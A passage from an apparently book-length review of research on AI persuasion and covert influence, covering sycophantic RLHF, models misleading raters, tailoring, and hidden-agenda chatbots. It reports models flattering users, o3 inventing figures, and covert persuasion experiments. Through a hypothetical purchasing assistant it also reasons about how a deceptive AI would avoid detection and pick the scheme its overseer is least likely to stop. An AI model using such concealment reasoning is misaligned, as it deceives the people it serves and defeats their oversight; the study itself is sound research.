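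Something like this may have happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model extremely flattering. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on this kind of training, a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, and the model replied that this was incredibly powerful. OpenAI withdrew the update (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). People noticed it because the flattery was so extreme, and a slightly less flattering update might have stayed.

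Some users object when they recognise flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who stopped conversing with the AI and used it only for practical tasks. This could make the problem worse, because people who stop chatting also stop rating conversations, and the remaining ratings come from people who mind flattery less.

### Making wrong answers convincing

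Flattery works when people rate how an answer makes them feel. Developers often ask raters to judge correctness instead, which should be harder to exploit. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), improves a model's answers or only makes them more convincing.

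Wen and colleagues used two different reward systems to train a model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer. The researchers also trained a model to write short programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each one. They rewarded this model when its code passed the two simplest tests available, because students usually wrote only a few simple tests.

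Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their work more often. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained answering model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so the students relied more on their own tests, which its wrong programs often passed. Its training had not included those tests and had only rewarded it for passing similarly easy ones.

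Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind these figures and, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and Carroll had himself co-led the experiment on users' feedback. If the bugs affected only the training, the figures still show that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, and that a badly designed reward can produce convincing errors. But they are no longer much evidence of what ordinary training does.

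Another experiment supports the original claim. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after training on human feedback. After training, more than 80% of its responses got the highest satisfaction rating, a rise of 48%. When advising shoppers in a test, it also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading people with true statements).

### Where trial and error runs out

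Trial and error needs many trials to detect small differences. Suppose the director approves 50% of invoices with one kind of covering note and 55% with another. By the usual statistical standards, the assistant would need about 1,600 invoices of each kind to detect the difference. At 20 invoices a week, that would take three years. Detecting a difference between 50% and 80% would take about 80 invoices in total, or four weeks. An assistant with a single target can therefore discover the target's obvious weaknesses but not the subtle ones, while a company with a million customers can find both in an afternoon. In the conversations about harmful habits, Williams and colleagues used 76,800 different starting points.

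The failures also have to be survivable. A company can afford to annoy some of its customers, and a scammer loses nothing when someone deletes an email. If each of the assistant's trials has a 1% chance of making the director investigate, it has a 45% chance of getting through 80 of them and practically no chance of getting through 3,200. It could practise on a simulated director, as the adversaries practised on a network, but then it would need a good reaction model before it started. (How much more covert influence demands, once being noticed is costly, is a further question.)

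Trial and error also depends on quick feedback. Williams and colleagues tried to train their model on results up to ten steps later in a conversation, but the training became unstable and produced no more manipulation than training on one or two steps. Better methods may fix this. Until they do, training on quick approval will tend to favour behaviour that pleases people now even if it harms them later, because the harm comes after the training has counted the approval. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) makes this point about flattery, which does well in short evaluations and can work against users' long-term interests. Selecting plans by early responses therefore gives an agent no information about late objections and can lead it to the plans that provoke them.

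Trial and error has the most trouble with new situations, because a habit that fits past responses gives no guidance on a plan that resembles none of them. The adversaries in the choice tasks lost most of their power when they faced a different kind of learner. Language models do better. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned on one topic consistently carried over to related topics, and often to other kinds of conversation. But those models had read an enormous amount of human writing before the experiment. The experiment's training may have taught them only that exploiting users is rewarded, and left them to work out how from what they already knew about people. An agent with only a record of what had worked would lack that knowledge.

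## Does modelling the individual make AI persuasion work better?

A language model learns from human writing how people in general tend to respond. It might persuade better if it also knew what a particular listener believes and cares about. Psychologists call the ability to explain and predict people's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to them *theory of mind*. If good persuasion depends on this ability, an AI that persuades people well must be modelling them individually, and it may already have some of what it needs to predict each person's objections. Researchers have tested whether knowing the listener helps by giving an AI information about its listener in some conversations and withholding it in others.

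### A game of selective disclosure

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three things. In a game about AI policy, these are the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, and the target starts out knowing five.

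The persuader can win only by telling the target some of the facts it lacks and withholding others. Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, while the target favours C and values safety, speed and trust. If the target learns that A speeds up development and that C makes models less safe, it switches to A. If it also learns that B increases both speed and trust, it switches to B. So the persuader has to share the facts about A and C and hide those about B. To know which facts to hide, it has to know what the target values and already knows. Moore and colleagues showed persuaders this information in some games, but in the rest persuaders had to ask for it or infer it.

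In the first experiment, the target was a computer program that always chose the proposal that best fitted its assigned values, given the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information, and it accepted every fact it received and ignored all rhetoric. Its values varied from game to game and could be strange. In one game, it counted student achievement, teacher satisfaction and economic competitiveness as bad. In the second experiment, people played the target using values the researchers assigned them. In the third, people acted on their own views, which the researchers estimated from a survey.

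The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal. The AI persuader was o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025.

| Target | Target's values and knowledge | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Shown | 65% | 22% |
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| People with assigned values | Shown | 66% | 35% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
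| People with their own views | Shown | 94% | 54% |
| People with their own views | Hidden | 43% | 37% |

Against the program, o3 did far better when it had information about the target. Without it, o3 did no better than chance, which Moore and colleagues put at 10% for this experiment. It stated about twice as many facts as the human persuaders and asked fewer questions. In one game, it praised a proposal for increasing development speed and public trust, and found out only later that the program counted both against the proposal.

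Moore and colleagues argue that o3 relies on associations between situations and persuasive moves, whereas people understand that a target's thoughts cause the target's actions. They acknowledge that o3 may instead be bad at planning several steps ahead or at keeping track of what it has learned. A program that volunteers nothing is also an unusual partner for a model trained mostly on cooperative conversation.

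o3 struggled to find out what the target valued. Once it had that information, it worked out what to disclose far better than people did. The charity's purchasing assistant might be closer to the second case, since it can read the director's emails.

### Why people were easier to persuade than the program

o3 did much better against people when their values were hidden, even though it asked them almost nothing. It put an average of 0.4 questions per game to the role-players and still won 51% of the time. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same disclosures would have won over the program in only 2% of those games.

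Some of the difference probably comes from ordinary cooperation. People told the persuader what they cared about without being asked. When two proposals looked equally good, the program stuck to its original choice, while people could go along with the persuader without ending up worse off. The role-players almost never chose worse than the program would have done with the same facts, so o3 wasn't simply exploiting bad reasoning. Persuaders could also try to change what people cared about, which was impossible with the program.

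The results with people are much less firm than the results with the program. Moore and colleagues excluded every game in which the target's first choice, before any conversation, didn't fit the values they had assigned or estimated. This removed 182 of 413 games with role-players and 224 of 422 games with people's own views. The 94% in the table comes from 18 games. With the excluded games put back, seeing people's own values no longer improved o3's results significantly. When values were hidden, o3's lead over human persuaders wasn't statistically significant in either experiment with people, although in the third experiment it becomes significant if the excluded games are included.

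Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 succeeded partly by flooding people with information, but their data give this little support. In the games with role-players, stating more facts didn't predict success after controlling for the persuader's identity, and longer messages were associated with less success. However, the game contained only nine facts, which gave persuaders little scope to use this strategy. Experiments on open political argument provide stronger evidence for it.

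### What newer models can do

Nobody seems to have published results for newer models on this game. The closest evidence comes from *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models can give people particular beliefs by acting instead of talking. A model could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms. For example, to make Sally wrongly believe that a marble is in a basket, it could let her see the marble there, send her out and then move the marble. Harder tasks required the model to create several beliefs at once, or beliefs about what someone else believed.

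GPT-5 succeeded in 80% of the 440 tasks that involved a false belief. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 48%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 36% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 34%, while two older and smaller Claude models failed almost every time. GPT-5 was the only model to beat the human participants. All the models were better at producing true beliefs than false ones, though the gap was much smaller for GPT-5.

If o3 failed against the program because it couldn't plan around another mind, GPT-5, which is itself no longer new, seems to have overcome much of that weakness. But Slater and colleagues told the models which beliefs to produce, and the characters obeyed every instruction, so the models never had to find out what anyone wanted, which is what o3 failed to do.

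Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a quiz, in which the model read a story and answered questions about who believed what. In 74 of the false-belief tasks, GPT-5 failed the quiz but produced the right beliefs when it could act. Overseers who only ask a model about people's beliefs could underestimate how well it can produce them.

### Tailoring compared with other ways to persuade

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much tailoring messages to individuals helps an AI persuade them. In experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

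To personalise a conversation, the researchers gave the model the person's first rating and their written reasons for it. They also trained models on this information and details such as age and political party. The table compares the average gain from personalisation with the gains from other changes, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Using a later version of GPT-4o, of the same size but with different later-stage training | 3.5 |
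| Choosing the most promising of several replies (open Llama models) | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most promising of several replies (developers' own chat models) | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Training a model with ten times as much computation | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

No method of personalisation added more than one point in any experiment. The gain is real and could matter to a campaign that reaches millions of people, but most of the other changes had a larger effect.

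The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind, and used it to choose between replies. This is a very pure form of reaction model. Its predictions, learned from thousands of strangers, helped the Llama models more than a description of the person they were talking to.

Personalisation can help only if different people respond best to different messages. Knowing the judge's threshold helped the prosecutor because a strict judge and a lenient one called for different investigations. A persuader gains little from knowing who is listening if the same facts about a policy work best on nearly everyone, and Hackenburg and colleagues think political issues are close to this case. In their experiments, simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could worked better than moral reframing, which presents a position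 in terms of the listener's moral values, or deep canvassing, which draws on the listener's experiences. They add that human persuaders might use these approaches better.

Every model could read what its listener wrote, so even an untailored conversation could respond to her particular doubts. The experiments therefore measure how much more persuasive a model becomes when it is also given information about the listener, rather than the full effect of knowing anything about her. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single 200-word message, and some of that difference may come from adapting to the listener, though a conversation also has room for more facts.

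*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) tested tailoring and conversation separately. In two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, GPT-4 tried to move people away from their views on immigration or on teachers' politics in the classroom. Some people read a generic message, and some read one tailored to their traits and beliefs. Others had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued with them or interviewed them about their own reasons to change. Most approaches moved people by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither tailoring nor conversation did clearly better than the generic message. The interviews, which relied most on what the person said, often did worst.

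Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 to 2 points or more, so they would have missed a gain as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. They also compared short summaries of the messages and found that tailored and generic messages made largely the same arguments, with GPT-4 mostly changing the presentation. A persuader that used its knowledge of someone to choose a different argument might gain more.

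### Evidence that tailoring helps

Other researchers have found larger effects. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Matz and colleagues (2024) in which ChatGPT matched messages to people's personality traits or political outlook. People found the matched messages more persuasive and were willing to pay or donate more. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a randomised trial, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), among the work that stresses the power of tailoring.

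These findings may not contradict the political experiments. Matz and colleagues included advertisements among their messages, and people probably differ more in what makes a product appealing than in which facts about a policy impress them. Some of the effects were also on how persuasive people thought a message was, rather than how much it influenced them.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) is an experiment on decisions that people make with an AI's help. Personalisation gave the AI more influence over what people did, without giving them any new evidence. People whose AI drew on their personal context said they felt more influenced, but recognising the influence didn't seem to protect them. The researchers detected no other change in how people rated the AI, so a developer who relied on users' ratings would see nothing wrong. That makes this effect more worrying than a slightly better political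 argument.

Personalisation might also matter more over time. For *Tailored to you*, 992 people talked with an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's AI received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a survey, and the third's received neither. How close people felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Personalisation did affect how people shared information and how receptive they were to advice. Akbulut and colleagues weren't trying to persuade anyone, so these results are at most clues about persuasion. They suggest that how the charity's director regards an assistant may depend more on using it every day than on what it knows about her.

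### How AI beats expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than skilled people, who should have had the advantage if persuasion depended on understanding the listener. The study compared AI models with members of the public, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. They moved people by 8.3 points, and AI moved people by 4.6 points more. After further coaching, in which the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, AI still led by 4.1 points.

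The AI's lead over the debaters disappeared when the researchers limited its messages to the debaters' length and speed. These limits cut the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely. Because the limits also made messages shorter and slower, they don't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. But among human persuaders too, the number of claims predicted success better than the number of words did.

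Attention to the listener didn't make up for this. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the rest, and AI outperformed them by 6 points.

AI was also more persuasive than humans when real money was involved. Claude Opus 4.6 and canvassers from a British fundraising firm asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

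One explanation Hackenburg and colleagues offer is that a persuader who makes more claims is more likely to include the one that matters to a particular listener. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only one of 50 arguments would change a person's mind, and that which one varies from person to person. A persuader who picks 12 at random has a 24% chance of including the right one, and a persuader who picks 37 has a 74% chance. Someone who knew the listener well would need only one. If this explanation is right, people differ in what persuades them, but an AI can make so many arguments that it hardly needs to know how they differ. Other explanations fit the data equally well. Each claim may persuade a little, or people may take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

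Manipulative tactics don't explain AI's success well either. At Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro talk to people in the UK, the US and India about public policy, investments or health supplements. They gave the model a hidden goal and, in some conversations, told it to use tactics such as false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. On public policy, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of its replies with this instruction and 8.8% without it, yet the two versions influenced people about equally. The instruction did change some outcomes on investments and health supplements. In the policy conversations, the model was less successful when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more successful when it attacked outsiders or tried to make people doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, so the model may have appealed to fear and guilt because people were already resisting.

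### Why concealment may depend more on knowing the target

Together, these experiments strongly suggest that an AI need not model individuals closely to persuade them. It can be quite persuasive with general knowledge of people and a large supply of claims. An AI's success at persuading people is therefore poor evidence that it knows what they value, let alone what they would object to.

Concealment is different because a persuader can't make up for knowing little about its target by saying more. In Moore and colleagues' game, a persuader that disclosed all nine facts to the program it was trying to persuade always lost, and one that disclosed facts at random won at most about 7.5% of the time. o3's success rate rose from 6% to 65% when it learned what the program valued, a far larger effect than any experiment on political tailoring has found. But Moore and colleagues built the program so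 that only the right selection of facts would persuade it, so this result shows only that knowledge of a target can be decisive. Real targets may seldom be so demanding, though an auditor who ignores charm and compares documents comes closer than most people.

Making many claims can also raise a deceiver's risk of being caught. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI set up for maximum political persuasion would make 22.5 checkable claims in a conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, which leaves about seven false statements in writing. In the later experiments with expert persuaders, the share of false claims had almost no bearing on whether people thought their partner had lied, but those people had little reason to check. The charity's director has months to check, and an auditor and several disappointed suppliers might help her. If each false statement carried the same 5% risk of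 exposure as a gap in the purchasing plan, seven would together carry a risk of about 30%.

o3 took this kind of risk in its games with people. When one target asked for more information about a rival proposal, o3 replied that it would cut energy output by about 18% and local revenues by about 10%. The game specified only whether each proposal would raise or lower such things, so o3 had made the figures up. The invention cost it nothing because the target couldn't look anything up.

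Like companies that test designs on strangers, the persuaders in these experiments could alarm a few people without failing. None of them had to go unnoticed for weeks or keep a belief in place. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations with AI, the average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An assistant that persuaded the director to trust its favourite supplier might have to persuade her again before the contract came up for renewal, and each new attempt would give her another chance to wonder why it was promoting that supplier.

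## What more must an AI know to keep its influence unnoticed?

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to avoid arousing suspicion for two months. They built an assistant much like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, when people had got used to the assistant, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

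- For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
- Another 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot.
- The other 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The secret instructions let the chatbot bring up basic income only when the conversation had a natural opening, such as a mention of jobs, taxes or poverty. It could then add one or two sentences for or against the policy, at most once per conversation.

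Eight weeks of this moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the covert effect would have shifted about 1% of votes and the open conversation about 21%. The covert effect was only just statistically significant, and weekly surveys showed no clear sign that it grew over time.

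### Why the covert chatbot persuaded so little

The chatbot rarely had a chance to make its case about basic income, which came up in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. The researchers had chosen the topic because it relates to everyday worries about money and work, but after five weeks only a third of the group had encountered it. Even after the researchers gave everyone an economic news story and suggested economic topics to discuss, 40% of the covert group never encountered it.

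This explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who heard the chatbot argue its side was 0.068 standard deviations, twice the average for the whole group but less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with few openings, but were no more persuaded.

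The mentions of basic income were also short, totaling a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Their effect may have faded by the final survey, whereas the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately after it ended. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the day before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, though the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data.

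Secrecy was the main reason the mentions were short, and it also made the shortage of openings worse. A chatbot that didn't have to hide its purpose could have raised basic income in any conversation and argued about it for as long as people would listen. But a chatbot can hide its purpose and still be fairly persuasive if people want to discuss the subject it is trying to influence them on. In an earlier trial on the same platform, the researchers paid people to talk with a chatbot about social media. Some got a version that secretly argued that social media is good for mental health. It moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced version, and the difference was still 0.10 three weeks later.

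The charity's purchasing assistant always has this advantage. It talks to the director about suppliers every day, so it never needs an excuse to mention the one it favours.

The experiment covered one issue, on which many Americans probably don't have firm views, so covert persuasion might achieve even less on a subject like abortion. But Velez and colleagues deliberately restrained the chatbot, and a company could train a model to be more persuasive or give it biased sources. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them warier than ordinary users. The researchers paid them to keep chatting, so we can't tell how many would otherwise have left.

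### What the secrecy relied on

Velez and colleagues tested different wordings of the secret instructions on real messages from earlier conversations, looking for one that would make the AI bring up basic income often and naturally. During the experiment, a second AI model judged whether each mention sounded natural or forced. If a forced mention came in the last paragraph of a reply, the system deleted that paragraph before the participant saw it.

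This screening is a suspicion model because it predicts what would sound out of place, but it doesn't predict informed objections. Many participants might have objected to a chatbot secretly trying to influence their opinions, but that objection would apply equally to smooth and clumsy mentions, so it wouldn't help the system decide which to delete. The system also had information about each person's view of basic income, but used it only to choose which side to argue.

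The screening worked imperfectly. Compared with people who used the ordinary chatbot, the covert group was more likely to say that their chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and that it felt biased (by 0.12). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 each). These differences are small, but the chatbot had argued its side in an average of only 1.2 conversations per person.

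Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured more directly how much less a persuader achieves when it hides what it is doing. They asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Afterwards, they asked people whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. To get the detection score in the table, they took the share of each person's named books that were sponsored, counted anyone who noticed no bias as zero, and averaged the results.

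| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

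The chatbots ran on five leading models of the time, which toned down their persuasion without any special training. When they didn't have to hide their persuasion, they often gave the other books flat descriptions or added warnings about them. When they had to hide it, they mostly dropped the flat descriptions, gave fewer one-sided warnings and relied less on telling people that a sponsored book suited their tastes. Current models therefore seem to have learned reasonably well what looks biased, presumably from human writing.

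The secretive chatbot was detected less mainly because it persuaded less. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the openly pushy one raised the share of people choosing sponsored books by 34 percentage points and the detection score by 14. The secretive one raised the share by 14 percentage points and the score by 6, so secrecy cut both increases by about 60%.

The basic income experiment shows a similar pattern. Measured in standard deviations, the open conversation changed people's sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them about four times as much as it changed their attitudes. The ratio was also about four for the covert chatbot, but its effect on attitudes is too uncertain for more than a rough comparison. A very good suspicion model should let a persuader drop the tactics people notice and keep the ones that work, gaining more influence for the same amount of suspicion. Neither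 experiment shows an AI doing this.

### How people notice influence

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, proposed that people learn what persuaders want and which tactics they use, and draw on this knowledge to cope with later attempts to persuade them. When someone recognises a tactic, the message takes on a different meaning. A shop assistant's compliment, for example, may start to sound like part of a sales pitch.

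This knowledge helps only if people realise that someone is trying to persuade them. *This is Advertising! Effects of Disclosing Television Brand Placement on Adolescents* makes this point about products placed in television programmes, where they look like part of the story. The director may be in a similar position when she approves an invoice. She would be wary of a salesman, but she probably doesn't think of her own assistant as selling anything.

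People can also notice what a persuader leaves out. Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater (2024), in *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, give the example of an online restaurant listing with no hygiene grade. A reader might take this for a glitch or suspect that the restaurant has something to hide. In their experiments, people were more critical of missing information, and more likely to remember that something was missing, when they learned about the restaurant or service from a conversation rather than an ordinary listing.

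These results suggest that hiding facts may be riskier for a chatbot than for a website. In Jin and colleagues' laboratory game, many people weren't suspicious enough of silence, but the game didn't involve a conversation. If the director asks her assistant whether there were any other quotes, a vague answer could alarm her more than a blank space in a spreadsheet would.

People may also resist influence because they feel it threatens their freedom to choose. Psychologists call this *reactance*, and it usually involves both anger and silent counterarguments. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015) explains that it can happen even when the advice is in a person's own interest. Reactance therefore differs from an informed objection. The director might resent a pushy recommendation that she would have agreed with after some thought.

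A deceiver can avoid some reactance by being polite and giving reasons. *Don't touch that dial*, a study of smart thermostats, found that people felt angrier and had more negative thoughts about changes to their settings when they got no transparent justification. An assistant could presumably get a similar benefit from a plausible but false reason, as long as nobody checked it.

To keep its influence unnoticed, an AI most needs to hide its purpose. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy without revealing its goal. It moved their attitudes by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label identifying it as an AI made no real difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew. But when the researchers also showed people the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide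 its goal, the effect fell to 6.3 points. These people counterargued more and found the conversation more manipulative, though they weren't significantly angrier.

The "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment had much less effect. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed which books were sponsored but didn't use this to judge what the chatbot told them about the books. The chatbot's instructions are much harder to misunderstand than the labels.

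### What people object to once they know

None of the experiments on covert influence directly measured whether people would object to a complete scheme if they knew about it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) comes closer. Its survey experiment asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to name a political issue that mattered to them, then imagine hearing from a campaign on the other side. The campaign used either a human or an AI chatbot, either to give information or to try to change the person's mind with persuasion techniques.

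The table shows how much people's average ratings on seven-point scales changed when the campaign tried to persuade instead of inform, and when it used an AI instead of a human.

| What people rated | Persuading, US | Persuading, UK | Using AI, US | Using AI, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to their freedom | +0.87 | +0.79 | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Acceptability of the approach | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
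| Disapproval of the organisation | +0.38 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.48 |
| Interest in taking part | −0.18 (not significant) | −0.23 | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |

People seem to object to persuasion and to AI for separate reasons. They see persuasion as a threat to their freedom, while they object to AI mostly because they think campaigns shouldn't use it this way. They disapproved of AI even when the chatbot was polite and only gave information. An AI that understood only the objection to persuasion might wrongly expect people to accept such a chatbot.

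People thought worse of the campaign because it used AI, but they were no less interested in talking to it. A system that learned only from whether people took part would therefore miss this objection. Similarly, in the basic income experiment, people with the covert chatbot sent about as many messages as everyone else but were less keen to keep using it.

The survey has weaknesses as a measure of informed objection. People judged short descriptions instead of something that had happened to them, and they didn't learn what the consequences would have been. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also asked only about opponents' campaigns on issues people cared about, which probably made the objections to persuasion stronger. And disapproving of a campaign on a questionnaire is much easier than acting on that disapproval.

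### Surviving discovery

Some influence lasts after people find out about it. In the book experiment, people could keep the book they had chosen or take a $1 bonus. About a third kept the book. Salvi and colleagues then told them which books had been sponsored and let them choose again. In each group where the chatbot had tried to persuade people, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, so roughly six in seven of those who had kept their book still kept it.

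The stakes were low, however, and the sponsored books weren't worse than the others, because the researchers had picked them at random. People who expect to enjoy a book have little reason to give it up when they learn that a chatbot persuaded them to choose it. They might react differently if they learned that a chatbot had persuaded them to buy a bad pension.

People who discover the influence can also turn against the persuader more than against the choice it persuaded them to make. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the chatbot still had half its usual effect on people who had seen its instructions, but they wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports a similar difference with a chatbot that secretly adapted to people's physical responses. Learning about this changed people's ratings of the chatbot more clearly than it changed the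 chatbot's effect on their attitudes. But they always learned about it halfway through the session, so their ratings may have changed because they were getting tired of the chatbot. If the charity's director found out about the dropped quotes, she might keep the printer paper but get rid of the assistant.

To go unnoticed in one conversation, an AI needs to know what would seem odd to the user. A suspicion model is enough for that, and the AI can improve it quickly because people often show their wariness at once. Staying unnoticed for months also requires knowing who else might check and what they could compare. Velez and colleagues point out that auditors could look for covert persuasion by repeatedly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers became more political. As with the long run of near-tied quotes, the overall pattern could reveal what the chatbot was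 doing.

For its scheme to survive discovery, an AI must also predict what people will do once they understand it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the purchasing assistant can help its favourite supplier in two ways. It can write a specification that only the favourite meets, which the director has a 10% chance of discovering, or it can choose the favourite whenever prices are nearly equal, which she has a 30% chance of discovering. An assistant with only a suspicion model would choose the rigged specification. But if she would stop the rigged specification 90% of the time after discovering it, and the near-tie choices only 10% of the time, the specification has a 9% chance of failing and the near-tie choices have a 3% chance. The assistant needs to know what she would object to in order to recognize that the more visible plan is safer.

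The AI wouldn't need this knowledge if her objections no longer mattered by the time she found out. For example, a contract she couldn't cancel would protect the supplier however angry she was.

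## Do AI systems that mislead people know that those people would object?

An AI may know what people object to even if it has no use for the knowledge, because language models learn from human writing, which is full of complaints, apologies and moral judgements.

The strength of the evidence depends on what "know" means. Models can usually state people's objections when asked. Some evidence suggests that they represent their own conduct as unwanted while misleading people. There is hardly any evidence that a predicted objection affects what they hide, which is what the argument about selective concealment is about.

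### What models learn from human writing

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith compares AI training with natural selection. Evolution couldn't make people care directly about passing on their genes, because until recently people had no concept of genetic fitness. Language models already have concepts such as honesty when developers start shaping their behaviour, so he thinks those concepts are more likely to guide them.

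Yudkowsky and Soares are less hopeful. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, another supplement to their book, they note that ChatGPT will say nobody should egg on a psychotic person and will then egg one on. They conclude that having a concept of goodness doesn't mean being driven by it. The example also shows that a model's answer to a general question reveals little about a particular conversation. ChatGPT had evidently learned that people object to such encouragement, but it may not have connected this with the user it was talking to.

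A refusal can be equally misleading about what a model knows of people's objections. When someone asked Llama 2, a model from 2023, for the best way to gut a fish, it refused, saying this wasn't ethical. It may have wrongly predicted that people would object, or its training may have made it refuse anything that sounded violent, regardless of what it had learned about fishing.

Language models predict common judgements very well when asked directly. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared models' estimates with Americans' ratings of 555 everyday scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. About 40 people rated how appropriate each scenario was, from 0 to 9, and the models estimated the average ratings. GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the averages and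 were closer to them than any of the 555 participants' own ratings were. In a second round, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0%.

The comparison favours the models, because they had to estimate the average while people gave their own opinions. Someone who doesn't mind singing in a lift would look inaccurate even if she knew that other people mind it. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness mostly report what they think the shared norm is. That is plausible, but the participants would probably have done better if asked to guess the average.

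The models also tended to make the same mistakes. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.73, while people rated it 6.43, perhaps because they pictured a hymn book. If different models fail to predict the same objections, an overseer who uses one model to predict people's objections to another model's conduct will miss them too.

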